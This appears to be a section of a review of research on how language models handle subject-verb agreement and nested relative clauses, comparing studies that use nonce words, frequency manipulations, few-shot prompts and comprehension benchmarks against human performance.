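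A short list can also make a model look worse than it is. For "The senators that the skater ___ are young", the original list contains only "like", "hate" and "love". BERT gave "like" a higher probability than "likes" and scored 0.67. Yet its most probable verbs were "meets", "encounters", "sees" and "faces", all correctly singular, and "meets" alone had a probability of 20%.

Some of the loss on long lists is unrelated to agreement. Newman and colleagues point out that "The officer" can continue with "experiences joy" or with "experience is overwhelming", where "officer experience" is a compound noun. Hao found the same problem with "like", and it is more common with a long list. The published part of the list includes verbs that can also be nouns, such as "beef", "garden", "lunch" and "stomach", and even "the", "growth" and "safety", which are not verbs.

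Newman and colleagues raise the compound-noun problem only for GPT-2, which predicts the gap from the preceding words alone. The same problem probably also explains why BERT and RoBERTa fell by 21 to 26 points on the clause after "knew" and by much less elsewhere. In "The officer ___.", a noun in the gap would leave the sentence without a verb, and a model that has the full stop in its input can rule the noun out. In "The bankers knew the officer ___.", the sentence already has a verb, so a noun can fill the gap. Newman and colleagues consider the ambiguity harmless when a phrase separates the subject from the verb. That seems too optimistic, because the last noun of the phrase can also start a compound, as in "the farmer near the parent company".

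*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a measure of agreement has to draw on many verb pairs, because results from a single pair mix up number with other choices, such as whether to begin a progressive or a perfect tense.

### Random words in every slot

Even with a long verb list, the beginnings of the test sentences still make sense, and their meaning may help a model find the subject. Gulordava and colleagues had already removed this help in 2018 by using grammatical but meaningless "nonce" sentences, nine for each original sentence from a treebank. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". To limit confusion between nouns and verbs, they left out any word form that belonged to another class in more than 10% of its uses.

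Their LSTM's accuracy on English fell from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonce versions. It also fell about 7 points in Italian and Russian, and 14 in Hebrew. A 5-gram model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 43.4% in English, so counts of short word sequences don't help with nonce sentences.

The modest English average combines two opposite changes. When a clause stood between subject and verb, the random words made the task harder, and accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. When the tested verb was the second of two joined by a conjunction, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%, because the filter on ambiguous words removed faulty cases like "if you have any questions or need/needs". Both changes are measured imprecisely, since there were only 41 English originals.

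Lasri and colleagues tested BERT separately on nine of Marvin and Linzen's patterns, filling them with random words from lists of 2,636 nouns and 444 verbs. When no other noun stood between subject and verb, random words lowered accuracy only slightly, except in the pattern without "that" whose ambiguity they later removed. When an attractor stood between them, accuracy fell to around 50%, although BERT did well on Marvin and Linzen's own sentences with the same structure.

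BERT did not always follow the attractor, because that would have scored 0% on these sentences. Guessing scores 50%, and so does always choosing the verb form that is more common in text. More likely, the subject and the attractor favored opposite verb forms about equally strongly, or neither had much influence.

Two of the nine randomly picked sentences that Lasri and colleagues print from this set contain agreement errors. One is "The bombings that the tune picks flows", which is labelled correct, and the other contains "the cage examine". If the full set contains such errors, BERT's true accuracy on object relative clauses is better than reported. These errors cannot explain the whole result, because BERT also failed on sentences with a prepositional phrase or a subject relative clause, and the printed examples of those patterns are correct.

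Lasri and colleagues tested which words mattered by taking Wikipedia sentences that fit each pattern and replacing one word at a time with a random word of the same class. In a sentence like "The mouse that the cats chase runs", replacing the subject, "mouse", made little difference. Replacing the attractor had a limited effect in the patterns where they report it. Replacing the tested verb or a word close to it, such as "chase", could hurt performance much more.

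Under the agreement rule, "chase" should not affect the form of "runs". Lasri and colleagues take the strong effect of words near the verb as a sign that BERT relies partly on word sequences it could have memorized. BERT also often did better on the Wikipedia sentences than on Marvin and Linzen's, and only the Wikipedia sentences are part of its training text.

Another explanation is compatible with BERT having learned a grammar. A reader can often tell from the word before the gap that the relative clause has ended. "Chase" normally needs an object, and in "that the cats chase" the object is "the mouse", so the clause is complete and the next verb must belong to "mouse". A random replacement like "happen", which takes no object, removes this cue and makes the sentence ungrammatical. Lasri and colleagues don't mention separating verbs by whether they take an object in this experiment, though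 they did so in a later one. Their result shows that BERT uses information about particular words near the verb, but not whether it uses that information to recall a phrase or to work out where a clause ends.

### How people do on nonsense

Gulordava and colleagues tested, in Italian, the usual assumption that people would get nonce sentences right because grammar does not depend on meaning. They asked native speakers online to read each sentence up to the tested word and choose between its two forms. People were right on 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonce ones, while the LSTM scored 92.1% and 85.5%. The LSTM was therefore 2 to 3 points less accurate than people on both sets, and its accuracy fell by about as much as theirs on the nonce sentences. People and the LSTM also made some of the same mistakes. In a nonce phrase meaning "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", both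 attached "pedestrian" to "rules" instead of "orchard", which is a reasonable reading because the phrase makes no sense either way.

Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, ran a similar comparison in English. For each of the nine patterns, they used 30 nonsense sentences and 30 of Marvin and Linzen's. They excluded words from the nonsense sentences if they were very rare or could be both noun and verb. Participants saw both versions of a sentence, such as "The admissions sing" and "The admissions sings", and picked the better one. The final data came from 270 people.

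People were less accurate on nonsense sentences in every pattern except the simplest, where the difference was not significant. Like BERT, they mostly lost the most accuracy in patterns with an attractor, though BERT's losses there were generally bigger. People also lost a lot on verbs inside an object relative clause, where the subject is right beside its verb and BERT has an easier time. Across the nine patterns, people's accuracy rose and fell with BERT's, with an R² of 0.65 on nonsense sentences, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly.

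Even speakers who certainly know the rule normally lose some accuracy on nonsense sentences, so a perfect score is the wrong standard for a model. BERT still lost more accuracy than they did when the sentences had attractors. The comparison on meaningful sentences is looser, because BERT was scored on all of Marvin and Linzen's set, while people saw only a sample without the verb "be".

### Rare verbs and rare nouns

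Random words differ from the ones they replace in both meaning and frequency. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, could separate the two because they trained BERT themselves, on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and could count every word and subject-verb pair in its training text. They combined 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, in singular and plural, into 7,526,400 nonce sentences like "The cities of chaperones play a long history". One of the researchers answered 154 of them under the same conditions and missed one.

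BERT made errors on 15.6% of the nonce sentences when the subject and verb had occurred in the same training sentence at least once, and on 17.6% when they never had. A model that had only memorized which verbs go with which subjects would be wrong half the time on the unseen pairs. On natural sentences the gap was wider, 3.3% against 8.8%, but the error rate on unseen pairs was still far below 50%. BERT had therefore learned something that carries over to new combinations. Hobbs and McCoy argue that pairings in the training text may still help a network learn the rule.

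The frequency of the verb forms mattered much more. When the correct form was at least 16 times as common in the training text as the wrong one, BERT's error rate on nonce sentences was 2.2%. When the wrong form was at least 16 times as common, the error rate was 62.5%, worse than guessing. "Combat", for example, occurs 102 times as often as "combats", partly because it is also a noun.

Frequent verbs differ from rare ones in other ways, so Wei and colleagues changed the training text to test whether frequency itself affects agreement errors. They removed every sentence that contained any of 60 chosen verbs and put back a fixed number. In one set of BERT models, each verb form appeared between 1 and 10,000 times, with singular and plural in equal numbers, and errors fell steadily as the number rose. In another set, they held the correct form at 100 or 1,000 examples and varied only the incorrect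 form, and BERT made more errors as the incorrect form became more common.

The result is quite different for nouns. Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020), in *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, scored about 700 to 900 nouns in each of three models, using 500 sentence pairs per noun for each of ten agreement and reflexive-pronoun patterns. Among nouns that occurred from about a hundred to a million times, frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation in scores. Some nouns reliably scored higher than others, often the same ones in different models, but Yu and colleagues found no explanation for these differences.

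The difference between nouns and verbs makes sense because only the verb changes between the two options. The subject noun is part of the beginning they share, so its frequency affects both equally and cancels. The frequencies of the two verb forms affect the comparison directly. If the subject makes the singular form 10 times as likely, but the plural form is 16 times as common to begin with, the plural still gets the higher probability.

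Models trained on little text give a rough idea of what happens with words that are nearly new. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 small models trained on 10 or 100 million words, using sentences such as "The strategist analyzes". The test words occurred anywhere from never to more than 512 times in the training text. For the 100-million-word models, agreement accuracy fell by 8 points from the most frequent words to the rarest, compared with 29 points on a test of word meaning. For the 10-million-word models, it fell by 13 points, compared with 32. Spelling may partly explain the smaller drop in agreement accuracy. If the vocabulary splits "strategists" into a stem and "s", a model can recognize the plural without knowing the word.

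### Rare words in recent models

In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP patterns with words from three frequency bands and tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral. Words in the rarest band, such as "enterpriser" and "songster", occur roughly once in 6 to 60 million words. Sentences with rare words were much less probable, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points from the common band to the rarest in the seven models without instruction training. The losses were largest where the answer depends on a fact about one word, such as whether a verb can be passive.

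Agreement accuracy mostly stayed about the same with rarer words, and it improved in one difficult pattern. With a relative clause between subject and verb, six of the models averaged 65.5% with common words and about 75% with the rarest. White and Arase attribute such gains partly to ambiguity in common words, since rare words have fewer alternative uses. For example, "The man bags" can mean that a man puts things in bags, but it can also begin a sentence about handbags for men. Accuracy on one other agreement pattern fell with rare words when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, but stayed stable when they asked the model whether each sentence was acceptable.

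White and Arase also looked up neighboring content words, such as a verb and its object, in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred there was 9.3% in the original BLiMP and 86.3% in the rarest band, yet average accuracy was only 3.7 points lower in the rarest band. Familiar word combinations therefore contribute little to these models' overall scores, in clear contrast to Lasri and colleagues' findings for BERT. The two experiments are not equivalent, though, because White and Arase's generator still requires suitable subjects and objects, so its sentences are odd but not completely random. As the 65.5% result illustrates, models of up to 72 billion parameters can also do badly on a basic pattern when nobody has vetted the words.

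### Nouns the model has never met

Made-up words are the strictest test of lexical independence because a model cannot have memorized their pairings with verbs. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko used invented words such as "wug" to study children's grammar. Studdiford and Misra adapted the idea to their two Qwen3-VL models, which accept images as well as text.

Studdiford and Misra added "wug" and "wugs" to the model's vocabulary as separate, unrelated entries, so the model could not use the final "s" to identify the plural. They initialized each word's embedding with random values centered on the average embedding of 28 common nouns in singular and plural. They trained only these two embeddings and left the rest of the model unchanged, so any knowledge of agreement had to come from what the model already contained.

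The model learned the words from 30 short examples in one of two conditions. In the text condition, the sentences showed whether the word was singular or plural, as in "One wug" and "Several wugs". In the image condition, the captions were identical apart from the new word ("Look at the wug", "Look at the wugs"), and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or two. The creatures were generated for the experiment because pictures of the original wug were probably in the training data. Studdiford and Misra repeated the training from 50 random starting points for each condition.

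The test used sentences like "The tiny wug near the trees jumps", with zero to three nouns between the subject and the verb, and verbs that the training examples had not paired with the new words. Both models scored above chance in both conditions, however many nouns intervened, but below their own scores for real nouns. With images alone, the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 74.4%, compared with 67.4% when Studdiford and Misra used a different creature and 69.5% when they used pink blobs on a white background. During training, the representation of "wug" also moved toward those of real singular nouns, and that of "wugs" toward those of real plurals.

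In the image condition, the model had never seen "wugs" next to a plural verb, so it must have connected the picture to a general notion of plural that it also uses for agreement. This is good evidence against a purely word-by-word account of agreement, but weaker evidence about sentence structure, because the subject in these sentences is always the first noun. The study also covers only two small models from one family.

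In 2020, Yu and colleagues tried something similar with BERT and GPT-2, training them on five sentences with "wug" as a singular and "wuz" as a plural. Sentences with "is" or "are", or with "himself" or "themselves", brought agreement close to the level of real nouns. Sentences that showed number only through meaning, such as "The wuz nodded in unison", hardly changed verb agreement, though they helped with reflexive pronouns. The images in the newer study also showed number only through meaning, but that was enough for verb agreement. The two studies used different models, training methods and cues, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

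### What a lower score means

A drop in accuracy on new words could mean that the model has no general rule. It could also mean that the model has the rule but hasn't learned whether a rare word is singular or plural, or that the new sentences have more than one reasonable reading.

Wei and colleagues trained two classifiers on BERT's internal states to test whether its agreement errors came from a missing rule or from uncertainty about particular verbs. The first predicted, from the position where the verb belongs, whether the sentence needs a singular or a plural verb. Its error rate did not depend on how often the verb appeared in BERT's training data. The second predicted whether a given verb form is singular or plural, with the subject hidden. Its error rate was high for rare verbs and fell as frequency increased. Together, the two error rates came close to BERT's own error rate on agreement.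 For rare verbs, BERT's internal states seem to have encoded which number the sentence needed but not which form expressed it. BERT needed somewhere between 10 and 100 examples of a verb to learn which form is which, although one clear example contains the information.

This explanation does not cover verbs with one very common form. For these verbs, the classifier identified the verb's number equally well however frequent the other form was, but BERT still chose the more common form. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has the agreement rule but frequency overrides it, or whether it lacks the rule for these verbs. It seems more likely that frequency overrides the rule, because BERT chose the right form in 82% of the nonce sentences whose subject and verb it had never seen together.

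White and Arase checked for ambiguity by asking three native English speakers to judge 720 of their sentence pairs. In the patterns where models did worse with rare words, people did too. They chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. The share of pairs they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%, often because they did not know a word. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two of the three people had answered as intended, the models' drop with rare words shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear sentences accounted for somewhat more than a third of it.

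BERT's failure on nonsense sentences with attractors is harder to explain away. Rare words cannot be the main cause, because BERT did well with the same word lists in patterns without an attractor. Ambiguity probably contributes, since people also did worse on these sentences, but their performance dropped less than BERT's. The remaining explanation is that BERT needed familiar words to keep track of the subject across a phrase or clause. Its rule for number applied to almost any word, but its way of finding the noun to apply it to was less general. Lasri and colleagues tested only one version of BERT, a 2018 design, and White and Arase's results make it doubtful that recent models depend as much on familiar words.

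If accuracy drops, a tester can narrow down the cause with a few extra checks. Testing the same words in the simple pattern shows whether the model gets their number right. Adding "that", or removing words that can also be nouns, shows how much of the drop comes from ambiguity. Grouping the verbs by the frequency ratio of their two forms shows whether the model does better on the more common form. A sample of human judgements gives a realistic upper limit for accuracy.

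## Extending the sentence patterns

Changing the words in a template shows whether a model's agreement depends on familiar nouns and verbs, while changing the pattern shows whether it depends on familiar arrangements of phrases. A model that relies on a patchwork of local rules can get all of Marvin and Linzen's patterns right and still fail on a nested construction such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds". In tests of such constructions, conclusions about language models have changed when researchers added three words to the sentence or placed two example sentences before it.

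### A failure predicted in advance

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues found in 2019 that an English LSTM carries a subject's number across a long gap in only a few of its units. In their study of nested dependencies, Lakretz and colleagues used this finding to predict that the network would get the outer verb right and the inner verb wrong, although the outer subject is further from its verb. They reasoned that while those units hold the number of "keys" for the outer verb, they cannot also hold the number of "man" across "near the cabinet".

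The prediction applies only when both gaps are long and open at the same time. In "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the verb "says" comes before the second subject, so the units are available again when that subject appears. In "The son that the boy observes avoids", the inner verb directly follows its subject, and other units that track the most recent noun can supply its number. Crossing the two factors, whether the gaps overlap and whether the second gap is long, gave four sentence types. The table shows the results for the second subject's verb when the two subjects differ in number.

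| Type | Example, translated from Italian | Prediction | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, successive | The son says that the boy loves | good | near perfect | few errors |
| Long, successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | near perfect | few errors |
| Short, nested | The son that the boy observes avoids | none | above chance, many errors | more errors |
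| Long, nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | below chance | just above chance |

Lakretz and colleagues tested the Italian LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues, which was trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. They generated 4,096 sentences per type. In most long nested sentences whose subjects differed in number, the network gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject, as they had predicted. It did better than chance on the outer verb.

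Sixty-one Italian psychology students then did a related task. They each read 540 sentences over two sessions, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, many with other kinds of mistakes. Each session began with 40 training sentences, and the students received feedback after every answer. The researchers counted it as an error when a student missed a wrong verb.

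Like the network, the students made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones. On the inner verb of long nested sentences, they did only marginally better than chance (p = 0.028). Lengthening the inner gap sharply increased the effect of mismatched subjects in the network, but did not significantly increase it in the students. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network lacks a recursive way of handling agreement. They left open whether people differ from it only in degree, with the network able to track one long dependency and people able to track two but not three.

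Chance is a rough standard for the students because 50% is the guessing rate only for someone who answers "correct" and "incorrect" equally often. A student who answered "incorrect" to every difficult sentence would catch most wrong verbs without checking agreement. The comparison with chance used only sentences with wrong verbs, so it cannot distinguish students who recognized agreement errors from those who tended to answer "incorrect".

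### Three added words

Transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, can draw directly on every earlier word, so they have less need than an LSTM to limit what they store. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested whether this solves the problem in English, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa. Their paper, *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, is the final version of the 2021 study with eight conditions.

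On short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are", the GPT-2 models almost always got the inner verb right, and the largest was close to perfect on both verbs. The English LSTM got the outer verb wrong more than 20% of the time. When a phrase such as "near the cabinet" separated "man" from "holds", every GPT-2 model fell below chance on the inner verb in the PSP condition ("The keys that the man near the cabinets holds"), and RoBERTa fell below chance in both PSP and SPS. All the GPT-2 models stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is farther from its subject, so distance alone does not explain the failure.

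The GPT-2 models also made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, while the Italian LSTM did the opposite. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the models favor the unmarked verb form, which is the plural in English ("hold") and the singular in Italian. If so, the attractors and this preference both favor the wrong form in PSP.

Two Italian transformers did poorly even on the short sentences, scoring below chance on the outer verb, and Lakretz and colleagues consider them undertrained. The comparison between transformers and people therefore uses English sentences for the models and Italian sentences for the people.

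Models also differ from people on verbs inside relative clauses without the extra phrase. In a second experiment, von der Malsburg and Padó varied the number of the main-clause noun and of the subject inside the clause. Most of their models showed the best-known human attraction effect, but they also showed many effects that people do not. For example, in grammatical sentences with a plural subject, the verb was easier for nearly all the models when the main-clause noun was singular, although theory predicts it should be harder.

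### Two example sentences

The Italian students had instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the beginning of one sentence. Lampinen (2024) argues in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* that this makes the comparison unfair. A language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including hurried forum posts and jokes in deliberately bad grammar, so the beginning of a sentence alone is a weak cue to answer like a careful participant in an experiment.

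Lampinen tested two versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, with 7 and 70 billion parameters. He used the English sentences that Lakretz and colleagues had released, 512 per condition, and, like them, compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. He placed two or eight correct sentences before each partial test sentence.

The two-sentence prompts contained only short nested sentences, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". The eight-sentence prompts also included simple sentences and one or two long nested ones. None of the examples came from PSP, and none shared nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test. Lampinen wrote three prompts of each length to check that the results did not depend on the wording.

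The table gives the larger model's percentage of errors on the inner verb, and the last column gives the students' errors the first time they saw each condition after training. For example, the beginning "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" is PSP, and the correct verb is "interrupts".

| Condition | No examples | Two examples | Eight examples | People, first encounter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
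| SSS | 25.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 14.5 |
| SSP | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 32.7 |
| SPS | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 | 27.3 |
| SPP | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 40.0 |
| PSS | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 61.8 |
| PSP | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 53.7 |
| PPS | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20.0 |
| PPP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.9 |

With two examples, the model made fewer errors in every condition than the students in the original experiment. Lampinen writes that its error rate with eight examples was below 10% in every condition, but his detailed results show 15.8% for PSP. The 7-billion-parameter model also made fewer errors than the students, with error rates in PSP of 24.6% after two examples and 21.6% after eight.

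Without examples, the model chose the plural verb in 25% of SSS sentences, although all three nouns are singular. This share rose to 41% when only the first noun was plural, 72% when only the third was, and 85% when only the inner subject was. The model therefore gave the most weight to the inner subject, which is the correct noun. It went wrong on PSP sentences because the two plural nouns and its general preference for the plural together outweighed the singular inner subject.

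Lampinen suggests that a fixed preference of this kind explains why the examples mattered mainly in difficult sentences. Suppose that the context favors the right form by an amount e, measured in log-probability, and that the model always favors the plural by b. After a singular subject, the model is right only if e is greater than b. In easy sentences, e is large enough that the preference causes no errors. Attractors reduce e, and uncertainty about the kind of text may also reduce it. If e falls below b, the model wrongly chooses the plural.

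Errors on the outer verb fit this account. Without examples, the larger model chose the wrong outer verb about 75% of the time when the outer subject was singular and the inner one plural, so accuracy can fall below chance on outer verbs as well as inner ones. Eight examples cut these errors to under 9% but raised outer-verb errors in PSP, where the plural is correct, from 3.7% to 21.3%. A weaker preference for the plural would produce both changes.

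Lampinen also reanalyzed the students' data. On their first encounter with PSP, after at least 40 training sentences, they missed 53.7% of the wrong inner verbs, which is no better than chance. Their errors fell over each student's five encounters with the condition, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.063). Only 55 students completed the experiment, so they may have been somewhat better than chance from the start. Still, the earlier claim that people succeed where models fail depended on averaging the students' results over a good deal of practice.

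People and the unprompted model also seem to make different errors. The students missed 61.8% of wrong verbs in PSS, where only the outer subject differs from the inner one, and 32.7% in SSP, where only the nearest noun does. Chinchilla did worse on SSP than on PSS. The students showed the same tendency when the inner subject was plural, with 40.0% errors in SPP and 20.0% in PPS. Each figure rests on one answer per student, but they suggest that the outer subject distracts people more than the nearest noun does.

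Lampinen then tested harder sentences with the same eight examples. Adding two more phrases before the inner verb, such as "by the bushes in the woods", raised errors in PSP only to 19.5%. Adding another level of nesting, as in "The people whom the actors that the boy behind the daughters interrupts", raised them to 38.7%, still below the students' error rate on the original PSP sentences. Errors in every other condition stayed below 9%.

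He infers that the model relies more on a noun's position in the sentence's tree than on its distance from the verb, since nouns close to the verb interfered less with agreement than one higher in the tree. In these sentences, however, the higher nouns always come earlier, so a model that was particularly sensitive to the beginning of a sentence would give the same result.

### Whether the examples teach the pattern

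A critic could object that the model merely copied a pattern from the examples in its prompt, in which case its score would be weak evidence of the grammar it had learned in training. Sinha and colleagues had already found that including grammatical sentences from the same test pattern in the prompt can raise accuracy by up to 20 points.

Some of Lampinen's own results support the reply. When he replaced non-nested examples with nested ones, one at a time, errors in PSP fell gradually. In another experiment, he shuffled sentences from his prompts, and one resulting prompt had mostly singular outer subjects with plural inner ones. With that prompt, the model made noticeably more errors on sentences with the opposite arrangement, so it did pick up number patterns from the examples.

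Other results are hard to explain by copying. In both sentences of the short prompt, the inner verb agrees with the noun right before it. Copying that rule would produce the wrong verb in every PSP sentence, but errors fell from 91.8% to 19.2%. The examples also fit a different rule, in which the first verb agrees with the second noun. This rule gives the right inner verb in all eight conditions. But in the sentences with another level of nesting, the inner subject is the third noun, so the rule would choose the wrong verb whenever the original outer and inner subjects differ in number. In the four conditions where they differ, the model's error rates were 38.7%, 8.8%, 7.9% and 0.1%.

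Prompts without nested sentences also helped. Lampinen used eight examples such as "The scientist researches what the teachers see", in which each verb comes before the next subject. The first verb therefore agrees with the first noun, the opposite of what the nested test requires. The model still made far fewer errors in PSP than the students.

Instructing the model to complete the sentences carefully and correctly made almost no difference. Introducing them as a famous linguist's examples of difficult but correct sentences reduced errors considerably, though performance on PSP remained worse than chance. This fits Lampinen's view that a prompt works mainly by indicating what kind of text will follow.

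The examples seem to have made the model apply an ability it already had. Two sentences are too few to teach a model agreement across a nested clause, especially when neither contains the difficult arrangement. The scores without examples still measure how the model continues an isolated sentence, so a tester should report scores both with and without examples. To limit copying, the examples should come from a different pattern and balance singular and plural nouns in each position.

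Lampinen did not test GPT-2, so his result does not overturn the findings on it. Even his smaller model is larger than any GPT-2 model, and smaller models usually benefit less from examples. Lappin, who reviews both studies, attributes the advantage of large models over people to memory. A transformer can access all the earlier words, while people lose track as a sentence grows. But this access is not enough on its own, since GPT-2 had it too and still made the verb agree with the wrong noun.

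### Asking who did what

To choose between "holds" and "hold", a model only needs to know whether one noun is singular or plural, so it could choose correctly without working out that the man holds the keys. Comprehension questions test whether the model has worked this out, and researchers have used them on deeper sentences than those in the agreement tests. Depth is the number of relative clauses nested inside one another. The sentence about the keys has depth 1, and Lampinen's hardest sentences have depth 2.

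In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) generated sentences of depth 1 to 4 from seven nouns and a few verbs. A typical sentence at depth 2 is "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". He used one set of questions about the innermost verb ("Who saw who?") and another about the next one out ("Who hit who?"). The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4, the best of the four models he tested, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt.

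| Question | Examples | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost verb | 0 | 100% | 50% | 38.5% | 19.5% |
| Innermost verb | 5 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 84.5% |
| Next verb | 0 | – | 16.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Next verb | 5 | – | 90.5% | 98% | 41% |
| Next verb | 25 | – | 99.5% | 100% | 84% |
| Next verb, nouns with and without adjectives | 20 | – | 87% | 99% | 60% |

The reply about copying is stronger here than against Lampinen, because Hardt's examples always had the same depth as the test sentence. At a fixed depth, the answer always occupies the same position in the sentence, so a model could learn that position from the examples, as Hardt himself points out. For the question about the innermost verb, it could take the two noun phrases to the verb's left. The question about the next verb makes this harder, and adding adjectives to some nouns ("happy teacher")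 prevents a model from counting a fixed number of words. GPT-4 still did well up to depth 3 with enough examples, although a model that counted noun phrases instead of words could have done so too. Hardt concludes that GPT-4 is much closer than people to an unlimited command of nesting, but that it is premature to say it has one.

His scoring accepted only answers that exactly matched the expected wording. The smallest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, scored 0.5% on "The teacher the student saw is happy". Answers in the wrong form probably explain much of that low score. Testing the model on a choice between two verb forms avoids this problem because the model does not have to write anything.

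*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) presents a larger test called CenterBench. A sentence of depth n has n + 1 nouns followed by their n + 1 verbs in reverse order, so the first noun is the subject of the last verb. At depth 2, for example, "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over" means that the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over.

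The test has 360 sentences, with 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each depth from 1 to 6. For the implausible half, Madhusudan and colleagues gave each noun verbs that belong to another, so that bicycles taxi and mailmen prescribe medicine. The number of nouns per sentence rises from two at depth 1 to seven at depth 6, and each noun has six questions, which makes 4,860 questions in each half and 9,720 in all. Easy questions ask what a noun did or who acted on it. Medium ones ask for the number of participants or refer to a noun indirectly ("the entity that was startled"), and hard ones ask for causes and consequences.

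They tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a reasoning version of each. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6. From depth 3 on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and by depth 6 the difference in overall accuracy exceeded 9 points. The table shows Claude's accuracy without and then with reasoning.

| Depth | Easy, plausible | Easy, implausible | Hard, plausible | Hard, implausible |
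|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% → 100% | 95.4% → 99.2% | 44.5% → 73.3% | 51.2% → 58.3% |
| 3 | 84.1% → 97.9% | 66.9% → 93.4% | 38.3% → 74.6% | 29.4% → 79.2% |
| 6 | 80.9% → 94.6% | 43.0% → 91.9% | 18.0% → 58.8% | 15.6% → 60.8% |

On easy questions at depth 6, Claude without reasoning scored 38 points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones. This suggests that it often answered the plausible ones from knowledge of what things usually do to each other, much as a model in an agreement test might use meaning to find the subject. Reasoning closed nearly all of this gap. But at depth 2, reasoning lowered Claude's score on medium questions about implausible sentences from 76.1% to 66.1%. In some written reasoning, models found the right number of participants and then rejected it.

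The hard questions measure more than sentence structure. At depth 1, Claude correctly answered 99.2% of the easy questions on plausible sentences but only 44.5% of the hard ones. It evidently understood who did what in sentences like "The dog that the mailman startled barked", but questions such as "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", whose expected answer is "none", are difficult for other reasons. On questions about consequences, the models even did better on implausible sentences (20.4%) than on plausible ones (14.8%).

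The plausible and implausible halves of CenterBench also use different nouns and verbs. Some implausible sentences combine unusual verbs with awkward prepositions, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". Madhusudan and colleagues reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. That is reasonable, but then the gap cannot show whether a model relied on world knowledge or had trouble with rare word sequences.

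In a pilot, 24 volunteers each saw one sentence. Accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths 1 to 4, and Madhusudan and colleagues infer that depth affects people less predictably than models. However, each figure is based on 18 answers from three people about one sentence, so the rise at depth 4 could easily come from an easier sentence or better readers.

CenterBench also differs from the agreement tests in that its verbs are in the past tense, so a model cannot use number to match them to nouns. The same is true of sentences such as "The sculptor that the model that the photographer interviewed inspired rested" in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, where o3 and GPT-5 scored 98%. A model that answers these questions correctly would probably also choose the right verb forms, but the questions do not test this.

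Tests of nested sentences do not seem to have covered any model released in 2026. GPT-5's 98% at depth 2 is a better guide to recent systems than the older models' scores in CenterBench, but it does not measure performance at depth 6. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proposes testing agreement by comparing "was" and "were" after beginnings such as "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", varying the depth and whether each noun is singular or plural. The paper recommends this over letting a model finish the sentence freely, because many different verbs would be grammatical.

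### The limits of depth and length

A recursive grammar, unlike Marvin and Linzen's, would generate such sentences at any depth. Here x and y again stand for singular or plural:

```
Sentence → NP[x] Verb[x]
NP[x]    → the Noun[x]
NP[x]    → the Noun[x] that NP[y] Verb[y]
```

The last rule puts one noun phrase inside another. The inner verb takes the number of the inner phrase, while the whole phrase keeps the number of its first noun. Without such a rule, each depth of nesting needs its own template. Even with a recursive grammar, any finite test has a maximum depth.

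A perfect score up to that depth does not show that a model has learned the recursive rule. In a sentence of depth n without extra phrases, the k-th verb agrees with noun number n + 2 − k. These positions are fixed for any single depth, so a model could in principle have a separate list of them for each depth in the test. A better check is to give examples at small depths and test at greater ones, as Lampinen did. Success shows that a model can go beyond its examples, but not that it could continue indefinitely. *Understanding LLM Failures* points out that transformers can handle matching brackets up to a limited depth without an unlimited rule. Some LSTMs trained on nested artificial sentences failed as soon as the test sentences were nested more deeply than the training sentences.

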